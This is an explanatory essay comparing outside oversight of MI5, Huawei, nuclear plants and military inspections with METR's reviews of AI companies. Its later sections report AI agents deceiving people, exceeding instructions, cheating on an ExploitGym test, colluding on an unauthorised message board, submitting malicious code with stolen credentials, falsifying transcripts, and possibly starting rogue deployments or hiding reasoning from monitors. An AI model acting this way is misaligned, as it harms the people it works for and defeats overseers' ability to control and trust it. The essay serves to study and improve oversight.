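When MI5 intercepts messages or collects data under a warrant, it must destroy every copy once it has no legal reason to keep the material. From 2010 it stored and analysed some of this material in a computer system that the courts call only the "technology environment". *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (Edis, Lieven and Flint, 2023) is the most detailed public account of what went wrong there. It is a judgment of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies. The table compares what people inside MI5 knew with what its overseers heard.

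| Date | Inside MI5 | What overseers heard |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | A minute of 18 November records that MI5 is keeping a vast amount of data it does not need | The commissioner then responsible inspects on 26 November and finds a good level of compliance |
| January 2016 | Staff identify data in "ungoverned spaces" | Nothing reaches the commissioner |
| December 2016 to March 2017 | A paper warns that MI5 could not assure outsiders that it was handling information legally | MI5 tells the Home Office of a "red" risk that it is breaking the law; the Home Office does not ask for details |
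| October 2018 | The board learns that systems are not handling data lawfully | MI5 tells the Home Office that it need not brief the commissioner, because the risk is now "amber" |
| January 2019 | On 24 January a committee of the board decides to tell the commissioner | On 31 January MI5's deputy head writes to him that putting the 2016 Act into practice has gone well so far |
| February 2019 | | MI5 gives notice on 21 February and briefs the commissioner on 27 February |

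On the same day as that positive letter, the prime minister told Parliament that the commissioner's report for 2017 showed "high levels of operational compliance and respect for the law" across the agencies and other authorities (reprinted in Parallel Parliament, 2019). The commissioner had written this in good faith. MI5 later accepted that it should have told him in 2016.

The colour ratings helped hide the problem. The Home Office official who oversaw MI5 until January 2019 said he had understood a "risk" as something that might go wrong in future. MI5 was already breaking the law, so moving the rating from red to amber made little sense.

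IPCO's inspectors arrived on 18 March 2019 and stayed for five days. They reported on 29 March that MI5 had clearly understood some of the dangers by January 2018 at the latest and should have told the commissioner. A week later the commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully and that judges had approved warrants without knowing the true position. He put MI5 into "special measures". If MI5 could not show that it would handle new material lawfully, the judges would probably refuse its next warrant applications.

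A second inspection in April produced two critical recommendations. In May MI5 disclosed possible problems in another computer system, some of which it had known about since 2016. In July inspectors told MI5 that it urgently needed to work out how much warranted data the original system held. By October they thought the safeguards were adequate, although MI5 had barely begun deleting old material. The commissioner publicly praised the speed of MI5's response and put some information about the failings into that year's confidential annex.

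Two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, took the matter to the tribunal. In January 2023 it ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014 to April 2019. According to the government's statement in Parallel Parliament (2023), it also found that home secretaries had acted unlawfully from December 2016 by approving warrants without asking enough questions, despite signs of trouble. The tribunal had no evidence that officers had tried to hide anything, and an earlier review by Sir Martin Donnelly, a former senior civil servant, had reached the same view. The tribunal called the board's failure to tell the commissioner a "serious misjudgement".

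For more than four years, reviewers with full legal access missed a fault that the agency had not disclosed. They had come close to finding it in 2013. After Edward Snowden leaked American intelligence files, the commissioner at the time asked every agency how it stored and deleted intercepted material. He found that MI5 kept some of it too long and deleted some of it badly. But he thought it impractical to demand big changes immediately and accepted a long-term improvement programme, much as Silicon Valley Bank's examiners gave the bank time.

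Once MI5 had pointed to the right system, inspectors needed less than a week to establish that the problem was serious. They might have found it sooner by asking for MI5's risk register and board papers, because the Home Office had been reading about a red risk since 2016. They could also have taken a random sample of the items in the system and checked whether MI5 still had a reason to keep each one.

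The commissioner's power to refuse warrants probably had mixed effects. In October 2018 an MI5 board paper warned that he might stop approving warrants if he learned of the problem, which gave MI5 a reason to fix it but also to keep quiet about it. In December another paper argued that he would see silence as a serious breach of trust if he found out for himself, but that argument would persuade only an agency that expects to be caught.

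Old technology remained a wider problem after the repairs at MI5. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists continued concerns about outdated systems for managing intercepted material at the public authorities IPCO oversees.

### Agent X: inspectors remove a correct finding

In the second MI5 case, the inspectors did find the truth, but then removed it from their report. The case concerns a neo-Nazi, known publicly as X, who informed on extremists for MI5. A former partner, known as Beth, says he abused her and used his work for MI5 to terrorise her.

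In June 2020 the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone was preparing a story about a person known as X. MI5's policy is to neither confirm nor deny that anyone is an agent, but its head of communications told De Simone that X was one, hoping to stop the story. In January 2022 the attorney general asked the High Court to prevent the BBC from naming X. An MI5 deputy director falsely told the court in a witness statement that MI5 had neither confirmed nor denied that X was an agent.

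IPCO had never examined X's case before that month. If inspectors examined a random tenth of agents' files each year, a badly handled agent's file would have about a 66% chance of going unexamined for four years. The real proportion is not public. A journalist's interest brought X's file to IPCO's attention.

Inspectors examined the case in detail in August 2022. They found several failures in how MI5 had managed X and looked after the people around him, and serious gaps in its records. They also concluded from MI5's documents that someone had told the BBC about X. In February 2023 they sent MI5 a draft so that it could check the facts.

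MI5 firmly denied the disclosure. Sir Brian Leveson, by then the commissioner, asked for records made at the time. MI5 could not produce any, but it sent copies of the evidence it had given to the High Court, and IPCO then removed the finding. According to De Simone's own BBC article, *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*, the final version of March 2024 stated that MI5 had planned not to disclose X's role. It also wrongly claimed that De Simone's witness statement confirmed that nobody had disclosed X's role to him. IPCO blamed the first error on MI5's assurances and accepted that the second came from its own reading of the statement.

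Unlike the engineers at the invented laboratory, IPCO changed its finding without seeing any new record from the time. The court evidence also came from MI5, so it did not independently support MI5's account, although it appeared to.

IPCO's defence is that whether MI5 had told the BBC was not material to its inspection, because MI5 should have kept a clear record of such an important decision either way. The final report criticised MI5 more strongly for not doing so. That is a reasonable account of what IPCO was there to check, but a reader of the final report would have believed something false about MI5's conduct, and the same falsehood was affecting Beth's legal claim at the time.

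The truth came out because De Simone had notes and a recording. In January 2025 MI5 apologised and admitted that it had given false evidence. By then the evidence had misled the High Court in two sets of proceedings, and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal as well.

### Two investigations that the High Court rejected

MI5's false evidence led to an internal investigation and an external one by Sir Jonathan Jones, formerly the government's most senior civil service lawyer. Both concluded that MI5 had made a series of mistakes and that nobody had deliberately tried to mislead the court.

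In July 2025 the High Court found serious procedural deficiencies in these investigations and held that their conclusions could not be relied on (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025, *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC*). The judges thought MI5 had explained itself piecemeal, and only because the court kept intervening. They added that the courts, the tribunal and the commissioner all depend on the agencies' candour to do their work.

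One failing was that neither investigation, including the one led by an outsider, had contacted De Simone, the other person in the telephone conversations. The BBC's *Judges order 'robust' inquiry into MI5 false evidence* reports that his material gave the judges a significantly different picture. The investigators considered it later, in good faith, but they had already cleared MI5 of deliberate wrongdoing, and the judges thought the investigators would find it hard to change their minds.

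The court recommended a new investigation under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, and the prime minister ordered one in September 2025. Leveson's deputy, Sir John Goldring, led it. IPCO was an awkward choice in one respect, because MI5 had misled it into rewriting its own report. But it had clearance and knew the files, and its report had been right before the rewrite. Even so, it had trouble getting all the relevant material. About fourteen weeks in, Leveson wrote in IPCO's *Agent X Progress update to The Rt. Hon. Lord Hermer KC* that more was still turning up, which he called "surprising" so long after the original case.

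Goldring's full report went to the prime minister, the home secretary, the High Court and the president of the tribunal on 6 July 2026. The public version followed ten days later. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises its main findings:

- The officer who had spoken to De Simone knew throughout what he had done and did not report it.
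- Other people in MI5 also knew, but let the false account stand.
- X's own file contained evidence that should have made MI5 look further.
- MI5 gave IPCO wrong assurances, and on the second occasion should have checked more carefully first.
- MI5's lawyers assumed that the people supplying evidence understood their duty of candour, and did not explain it.

LBC's *Britain’s top spy chief should face contempt proceedings* adds that Goldring concluded the false account was based on this officer's lies to colleagues. Earlier investigators had attributed the same events to mistakes. Independence alone may not explain why Goldring reached a different conclusion, because he had advantages they lacked, including De Simone's evidence from the start and a court ruling that listed his predecessors' errors.

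MI5 accepted the findings "without reservation" at a hearing in September, according to JNS's *Britain’s MI5 security agency admits officers gave false evidence*. It had already paid Beth compensation. *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (Lawless, 2026) reports that the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised to strengthen oversight of MI5.

On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided against contempt proceedings over misleading evidence against MI5, its head or individual officers, because they would not be in the public interest. Police can still send evidence of a crime to prosecutors (Cyprus Mail, *MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence, court rules*, 2026).

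In *Spies and judges*, the lawyer David Allen Green criticises the decision. By his account, the judges said that a fine would divert money from fighting terrorism and that the court was not well placed to test the evidence. He answers that courts fine water companies and charities all the time, and that testing evidence is their job. But he accepts that a court cannot simply adopt someone else's findings, and that disputes over the facts made contempt proceedings difficult. He doubts that prosecutors will act now that judges have declared a case against MI5 to be against the public interest.

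MI5's case shows other agencies the likely penalty for giving a reviewer a false assurance. So far MI5 has faced embarrassment, a settlement and closer supervision, but no court has punished anyone. MI5 might have avoided even these consequences. Centre for Women’s Justice's *IPCO report confirms 'serious failings’ by MI5 to manage the risks*, by Beth's lawyers, points out that the public could examine MI5's handling of X only because X had told Beth about his role and MI5 later had to confirm it. Beth worries that there may be other agents like him.

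### Huawei pays for its own inspectors

Britain tried a different arrangement with Huawei, the Chinese company whose equipment carried much of the country's telephone and internet traffic. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the government. Engineers there search Huawei's products and source code for weaknesses. They have British security clearance, but Huawei employs them.

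In 2013 the Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded by giving GCHQ, its electronic intelligence agency, the leading role in choosing the centre's senior staff. In 2014 it also set up an oversight board chaired by a senior GCHQ official, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair and members from government and the telephone companies. Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters and found no major concerns.

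The board published an annual verdict. In 2018 it could give only limited assurance that Britain was managing the risks from Huawei's equipment. In 2019 it reported serious defects in how Huawei wrote software and no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before. The centre also could not generally confirm that the code it had inspected was the same code that ran in British networks, so even a thorough inspection might not have covered the software in use. The board published examples of poor engineering but left out details of individual weaknesses that an attacker could use. British officials did not think the defects were the work of the Chinese state.

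The laboratory reported these harsh findings even though it depended on the company for money. Company funding seems less dangerous when someone else chooses the senior staff, receives the results and decides what to publish. Ernst & Young's audits are weaker evidence than they may appear, because they could show whether headquarters had interfered but not whether the engineers had missed something.

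Publication did not get the faults repaired quickly either. In July 2020 the government ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Its main stated reason was that new American sanctions would cut Huawei off from trusted chip suppliers, so the ban is poor evidence that the board's findings led to action.

### American nuclear plants after 2001

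Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published almost everything about its security inspections of nuclear plants. Anyone could look up a plant's violations and compare the plant with others. The NRC's *Possible Improvements to the Level of Openness and Transparency of Information* describes how this changed.

In 2002 the NRC began to withhold information that would give a terrorist a "clear and significant benefit". It later widened this considerably, to any information that could reasonably be expected to be useful in an attack. In August 2004 it removed all security inspection results from public view. Congress received a classified report each year and the public received a general version, an arrangement that became law in 2005. From 2006 the NRC released the cover letters of security inspection reports, but without details of any finding.

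In 2004 the NRC also began withholding safety inspections of certain plants that make nuclear fuel, under a policy meant to stop terrorists. At one of these plants, Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, about 35 litres of a highly enriched uranium solution leaked in March 2006 and could have started an accidental chain reaction. Because of the policy, the plant's neighbours and the rest of the public did not hear about the leak until the following year. In 2007 the NRC's commissioners told staff to redact and release many of the withheld safety documents, which the agency had done by 2008.

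The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American campaign group, accepted that some information had to be secret after 2001. But according to UCS (2008), NRC staff had already rechecked the security results after the attacks, judged them safe to publish and put them back online. The commissioners overruled the staff in 2004 without publicly explaining what had changed. UCS suspected that the commissioners feared bad press. The NRC was about to resume exercises in which mock attackers try to reach a reactor's vital equipment, and plants had often failed these before 2001. The timing fits that explanation, but UCS had no direct evidence of the motive.

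UCS's complaint about the public summaries is easier to check. The report for 2007 gave only a three-year total of ten findings from 66 mock-attack inspections. That total doesn't show whether security was improving, with perhaps six findings in the first year and one in the last, or getting worse. Yearly totals would show which, without naming a plant. UCS also found that companies disagreed about what was secret. When the NRC publicly asked plants five questions about whether guards stayed alert, Exelon published all its answers and the Tennessee Valley Authority published nothing, not even a cover letter.

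The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), another watchdog group, wanted results published once plants had fixed the faults. POGO's *Public Comments on "Security Inspection and Security Performance Assessment of NRC Licensees"* (2008) notes that, according to the NRC, plants put protective measures in place before the inspectors leave. If so, an attacker who later reads about a fault will be unable to exploit it. This is a good argument for publishing a fault that only one plant has, but other plants may unknowingly have the same weakness, so the NRC would have to warn them first.

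POGO also expected publicity to improve plants that had not failed. Two decades after operators slept in the control room at Peach Bottom, someone filmed guards sleeping at the plant. POGO says other plants became more vigilant afterwards, and quotes one company telling its staff "we don't want a Peach Bottom here". It also criticised the tests, because plants had six to eight months' notice and could choose which guards took part. Members of the public who read the summary would not have known how much better this made the results look.

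UCS proposed that a temporary panel, including a reporter and someone from a public interest group, get clearance to compare the secret and public reports. The panel would then issue what amounts to a redaction statement, telling the public whether the NRC was withholding information for good reasons and whether the public report summarised the secret one fairly.

### The Pentagon withholds the grades

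The American military inspects the units that look after its nuclear weapons. It had always kept the details secret, but it used to disclose whether a unit had passed. In July 2017 the Associated Press reported that the Pentagon had stopped releasing even the pass-or-fail results.

A spokesman for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, defended the change as a way to keep adversaries from learning about weaknesses. Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, replied that the policy did not distinguish real secrets from incompetence. He agreed that weapons technology should stay secret but thought the public should hear about negligence.

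The old practice of disclosing inspection results had been useful. In August 2013 the public learned that the missile unit at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had failed a safety and security inspection. A few months later the Air Force disclosed that launch officers there had cheated on tests of their knowledge, and the defence secretary ordered reviews of the whole nuclear force. Those reviews followed several embarrassments, so the failed inspection was not their only cause.

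Officials have a stronger case for withholding a grade on the day of the inspection than for withholding it permanently. An enemy who hears of a failure immediately learns that a particular base is weak now, but learns much less if the failure is announced after the base passes a repeat inspection. Publishing national totals, as UCS wanted for power plants, would protect military bases less well. The NRC could hide a failure among dozens of plants, but the United States has only three bases for its land-based nuclear missiles.

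## What have outside reviewers learned inside AI companies?

Before the embedded evaluator agreements of autumn 2026, outside reviewers of AI companies generally saw only what the companies chose to show them and could not demand files, as Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner can from MI5. Much of the published evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do without human help.

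METR began by testing GPT-4 for OpenAI and Claude for Anthropic in 2023, while it was still part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. These tests were much more limited than a review, and METR later asked people not to describe them as an audit. It had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to report its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected the findings to affect the models' release. METR never tested the final version of GPT-4. It also could not train the model further on particular tasks, which might have revealed abilities that other tests missed.

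*Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 reports that METR had published by September 2026 on tests it ran in partnership with AI companies. METR accepts free use of models but no payment, so unlike the auditors in Gujarat, it does not depend on fees, though it still depends on the companies for access.

Tests of a model also reveal only part of the danger. A model that can break into computers is more dangerous if a company runs thousands of copies on its own servers than if it stays in an isolated test environment, and outsiders usually cannot tell which is happening.

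### Four companies in one review

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how AI companies used AI themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works on a problem. Each also supplied non-public information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

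METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its secrets METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four. It ran to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements. Some earlier arrangements had required METR to submit its reports to companies for approval, but this time the companies could not veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

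METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected this to change within months as models improved.

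According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategic judgement. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish, or appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

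Private access gave METR evidence that the public lacked. Companies told it about incidents they had not published and gave it information about how their models were built. From that information, METR concluded that none of the most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. An outsider who could only question the models would have struggled to establish this. Other evidence consisted of the companies' own statements, for example that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable.

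### What readers can infer from the Frontier Risk Report

METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and listed its limits. A company that had not yet approved the use of its information could leave without METR telling the public. If six companies had started and the two with the weakest safeguards had left, the public would have received the same report on the same four companies. Readers therefore cannot assume that the four are typical, or tell whether an absent company refused, withdrew or was never asked.

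Companies could leave METR's review silently, which weakens its reassuring finding more than its warning. METR found that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment at the four companies that were willing to be examined, and they could probably do so at a less willing company with equally capable models. METR also concluded that agents could not keep a rogue deployment going, but that conclusion depends partly on the four companies' safeguards, and another company's might be worse.

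The report opens with a redaction statement, in which METR says that companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes a removal. METR noted only the removals it considered highly relevant, which it admits was a subjective judgement. It left others unmarked, including some interesting details that supported its main claims. A reader who trusts METR's judgement can infer that the unmarked removals would not have changed the conclusions, but has fewer examples with which to test that judgement. Companies could also ask METR to anonymise information, so a reader might learn of a problem without knowing which company had it.

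METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. Any careful reviewer drops weak claims, but METR said that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions, so it may have held criticism to a higher standard than praise. If a reviewer has ten favourable and ten critical claims, all equally uncertain, and cuts five of the critical ones, readers will see twice as much praise as criticism.

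METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so its report is not a guide to which of the four is safest. Under INPO's confidential system, by contrast, the heads of nuclear companies learn how their plants compare. METR stood by its conclusions despite these limits, but wanted future assessments to have clearer rules about what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

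### Anthropic's first sabotage report

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its own models. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed the risk of sabotage, in which an AI system acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible.

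METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk over about two months (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). It saw the full report, an internal Anthropic review of it, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed an internal threshold for autonomy. METR also gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that no training had quietly reduced an ability METR was assessing.

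To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. This is a good method because those employees cannot simply repeat the official answers. But METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one person is unlikely to know about a problem confined to another team.

The most useful discovery came from a follow-up question METR asked Anthropic about training. Researchers read a model's chain of thought partly to see whether it is planning something harmful. If training penalises a model for writing down a bad plan, the model may learn to leave such plans out of its chain of thought while still making them. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might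 not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information about the problem.

Anthropic's own staff checked an answer because METR asked for the evidence behind it, so METR did not have to find the fault in a file. The episode is also a reason for caution about the Frontier Risk Report, which relied partly on similar statements from four companies.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might act on bad aims almost automatically, without any reasoning that researchers could read. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed three and nine. The drop is only a rough measure of what Anthropic changed, because METR also added some issues between the two versions.

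Most of those changes improved the report but not the model, which is no less dangerous after a company corrects an overconfident sentence. METR also recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure on the chain of thought, and found the company's plans for future models promising. However, *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, includes a section on Anthropic exposing the chain of thought to "grading pressure", which suggests that disclosing the problem did not end it.

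METR gave more detail about Anthropic's redactions than a simple redaction statement would. It described the kinds of information removed and said whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether the public lost more than the company gained, and whether the removals affected METR's own disagreements. METR found the redactions reasonable but asked Anthropic to summarise how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two models. Anthropic added some of that information to the public version.

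### Later reviews of Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic asked METR to review a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found the argument less convincing. Anthropic relied on tests of the model's behaviour, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. METR thought Anthropic had not examined this possibility closely enough.

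METR also objected to how Anthropic described a survey of its staff. Anthropic reported that none of 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting tools. At first, however, three had thought it likely and two already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have had good reasons, but METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

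Even without that problem, 16 people are too few. If a tenth of all staff thought the model could replace a junior researcher, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them almost one time in five. Staff could also be wrong about what the model can do, so METR recommended testing its abilities directly.

METR dropped some of its objections because of private information. For example, it dropped one after Anthropic explained privately why the model had become less likely to refuse work on AI safety research. Readers cannot judge that explanation because it was private. In another private exchange, Anthropic said that one of its experiments had methodological flaws and had probably overstated a worrying ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had unnoticed flaws.

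Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft, and METR then removed two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) published both the original and updated reviews, and the updated one lists every issue METR removed. Readers can therefore see how METR's criticism changed and which of Anthropic's revisions prompted the changes. Anyone who had only IPCO's final report, by contrast, could not tell that IPCO had removed its correct finding about Agent X.

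Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but did not use it. METR had to rephrase one minor issue to reveal less about how the model was trained. A veto can make published reviews look better than the full set, because the harshest may never appear. Anthropic reduced this danger by allowing METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way. If no review had followed, outsiders would have known to ask why. If a company had silently left the Frontier Risk Report, they would not have known to ask.

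In May, METR (2026) published a more critical review, this time of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it.

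METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported, since the model's release, that the model had automated an important field of research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, but its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found the support for the conclusion inadequate.

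METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews. This could mean that the risk was low or that METR was too lenient, though its detailed objections are evidence against leniency. In both 2026 reviews, METR was also reassured by the model's record after release, which anyone could have observed. Confidential access helped METR find weak arguments more than it helped establish that the models were safe.

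Anthropic's next report, in August, did discuss partial acceleration. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. METR's criticism may have prompted this, but the growing use of Claude inside Anthropic was also a reason to discuss it. METR's *Updates* lists a 20 October review of the August report's section on misalignment and a 5 November review of its section on automated research.

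### Six days at OpenAI

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to break into software by using a particular weakness. Some of the tasks are impossible, and agents given these began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another posted over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack that seemed aimed more at learning how the test was scored than at stealing the answers.

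The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because their first two private reports identified problems with the records.

| Visit | Reason for the visit | Agent transcripts available |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | The original plan | About 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in |
| 5–6 August | The first report questioned how OpenAI had assembled the records | The same set |
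| 15–16 August | The second report said the records were incomplete | 1,196 more, some of them duplicates, from agents that had used the main message board |

Searching for signs of a break-in is a reasonable way to study the break-in, but it can miss agents that only planned or encouraged it. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, the fuller records showed that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

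They also tested whether the new set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. A reviewer who cannot search a company's systems directly can use this method to check what the company hands over, as long as one set of records leaves traces in another.

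OpenAI let the investigators question nine of its researchers, and METR found them forthcoming. But the investigators could not test the unreleased model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI also limited the investigators to events from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and an attack on OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The agreement covered seven questions about the agents and their behaviour, including one added at OpenAI's request. The investigators could not assess whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate. Their review is therefore good evidence of what happened during the incident but provides almost no evidence about whether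 it could happen again.

### Using AI to investigate AI

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so a transcript of four million tokens has roughly three million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 200 hours to read it, so three people could not have finished it in six days.

The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. METR said these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these errors, but not always quickly, and expected there were others.

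The AI analysts could also understate bad behaviour. One agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit malicious changes to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-sounding description. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, although it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. METR saw no sign that the analysts had lied but could not rule it out. Using another company's model would have reduced the conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential transcripts. The investigators could instead have inserted invented episodes into the transcripts and counted how many the analysts reported accurately. This would not reveal every kind of error, but it would give readers a measure of the analysts' reliability.

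The records were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR considered large-scale tampering unlikely, partly because it would have expected to see some intermediate attempts.

### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood to describe the general scope and terms of their work but could redact any other non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought to 30. The private report contained more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how it trained and used the main model.

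The background on training may matter most, because readers need to know what was unusual about this model to judge whether others will behave the same way. A person familiar with earlier reviews told Reuters that outsiders may need information a company considers valuable in order to judge a risk. The paraphrases matter less, but they make it harder for readers to check METR's interpretation of an agent's motives.

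The investigators said that, apart from the redactions they had noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. A redaction statement does not cover such changes. For example, a reviewer could move a serious finding from the first page to the fortieth without removing any information, and fewer people would read it.

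METR acknowledged that it wanted to keep good relations with the companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though the investigators stood by their conclusions. The worry resembles the hospitals' argument for controlling their own reviews, and it is reasonable as long as companies can refuse to be examined. But readers cannot tell how the report would have differed if OpenAI had been obliged to let the investigators in.

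### Can reviewers keep the secrets?

A company that shares secrets with outside reviewers has to trust their security as well as their discretion. METR is an attractive target because it holds confidential information from several competing companies. Each additional reviewer also increases the risk. If five reviewers each had an independent 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10%.

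METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR. Only researchers who work on an unreleased model can see its output. They refer to the model by a codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company made it. New staff practise answering awkward questions and learn, for example, that admitting they lack access to one model can reveal which others they have.

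Secrecy also restricts what METR's staff can say in public. They may not comment on AI companies using non-public information, and outside official communications they should avoid sweeping statements, such as saying that no company has anything close to a certain ability. This protects the companies, but it also prevents some of the best-informed outsiders from correcting a false claim when that would mean drawing on what they have seen.

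METR described these rules in February 2026. In March, an attacker got in through a server that the rules had not kept under control. A researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal server, using an app written largely by AI. A fault in the app silently switched off the login check. According to METR (2026), the attacker asked an agent for the key that gave it access to a company's public models, then used about $600,000 in computing credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests often use models heavily and because the company had donated the credits, so there was no rising bill to alert anyone.

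In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to advanced AI models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a way for outsiders to query one of its databases. The database was supposed to contain only results from public models, but it also contained data from sensitive ones. METR took the service down after the warning, then put it back online a few days later without noticing the fault. An independent security researcher later found and reported the fault. The hackers had probed the same service, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the fault or seen any private data.

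METR and its security consultants believe nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public services from its internal systems and tightened its rules on personal servers. A reviewer can also avoid storing some secrets by reading them on the company's premises, as the investigators did at OpenAI. However, this gives the company more control over what the reviewer sees and for how long.

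METR published its account of the two incidents in August. It first showed the text to several of the AI companies and made minor wording changes after they commented.

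## Who controls access and publication at AI companies?

METR could look inside OpenAI and Anthropic only because both companies agreed, and either could have refused the next request. In September 2026 the heads of both companies promised outside evaluators much more access. The agreements OpenAI signed with four evaluators in November gave them considerably less than the company had promised.

### Access like an employee's

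On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that all leading AI companies give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, he wanted them to check that companies keep their safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether models behave as intended. Reuters reported that he also thought they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised similar access the same day, and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence" for its assessors.

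The promise matters because an employee can follow up on a clue. If someone mentions in a team's chat that a monitor was off for a weekend, an employee can open that weekend's logs and ask the engineer on duty what happened. An outsider who has only a copy of the model would not hear about the monitor.

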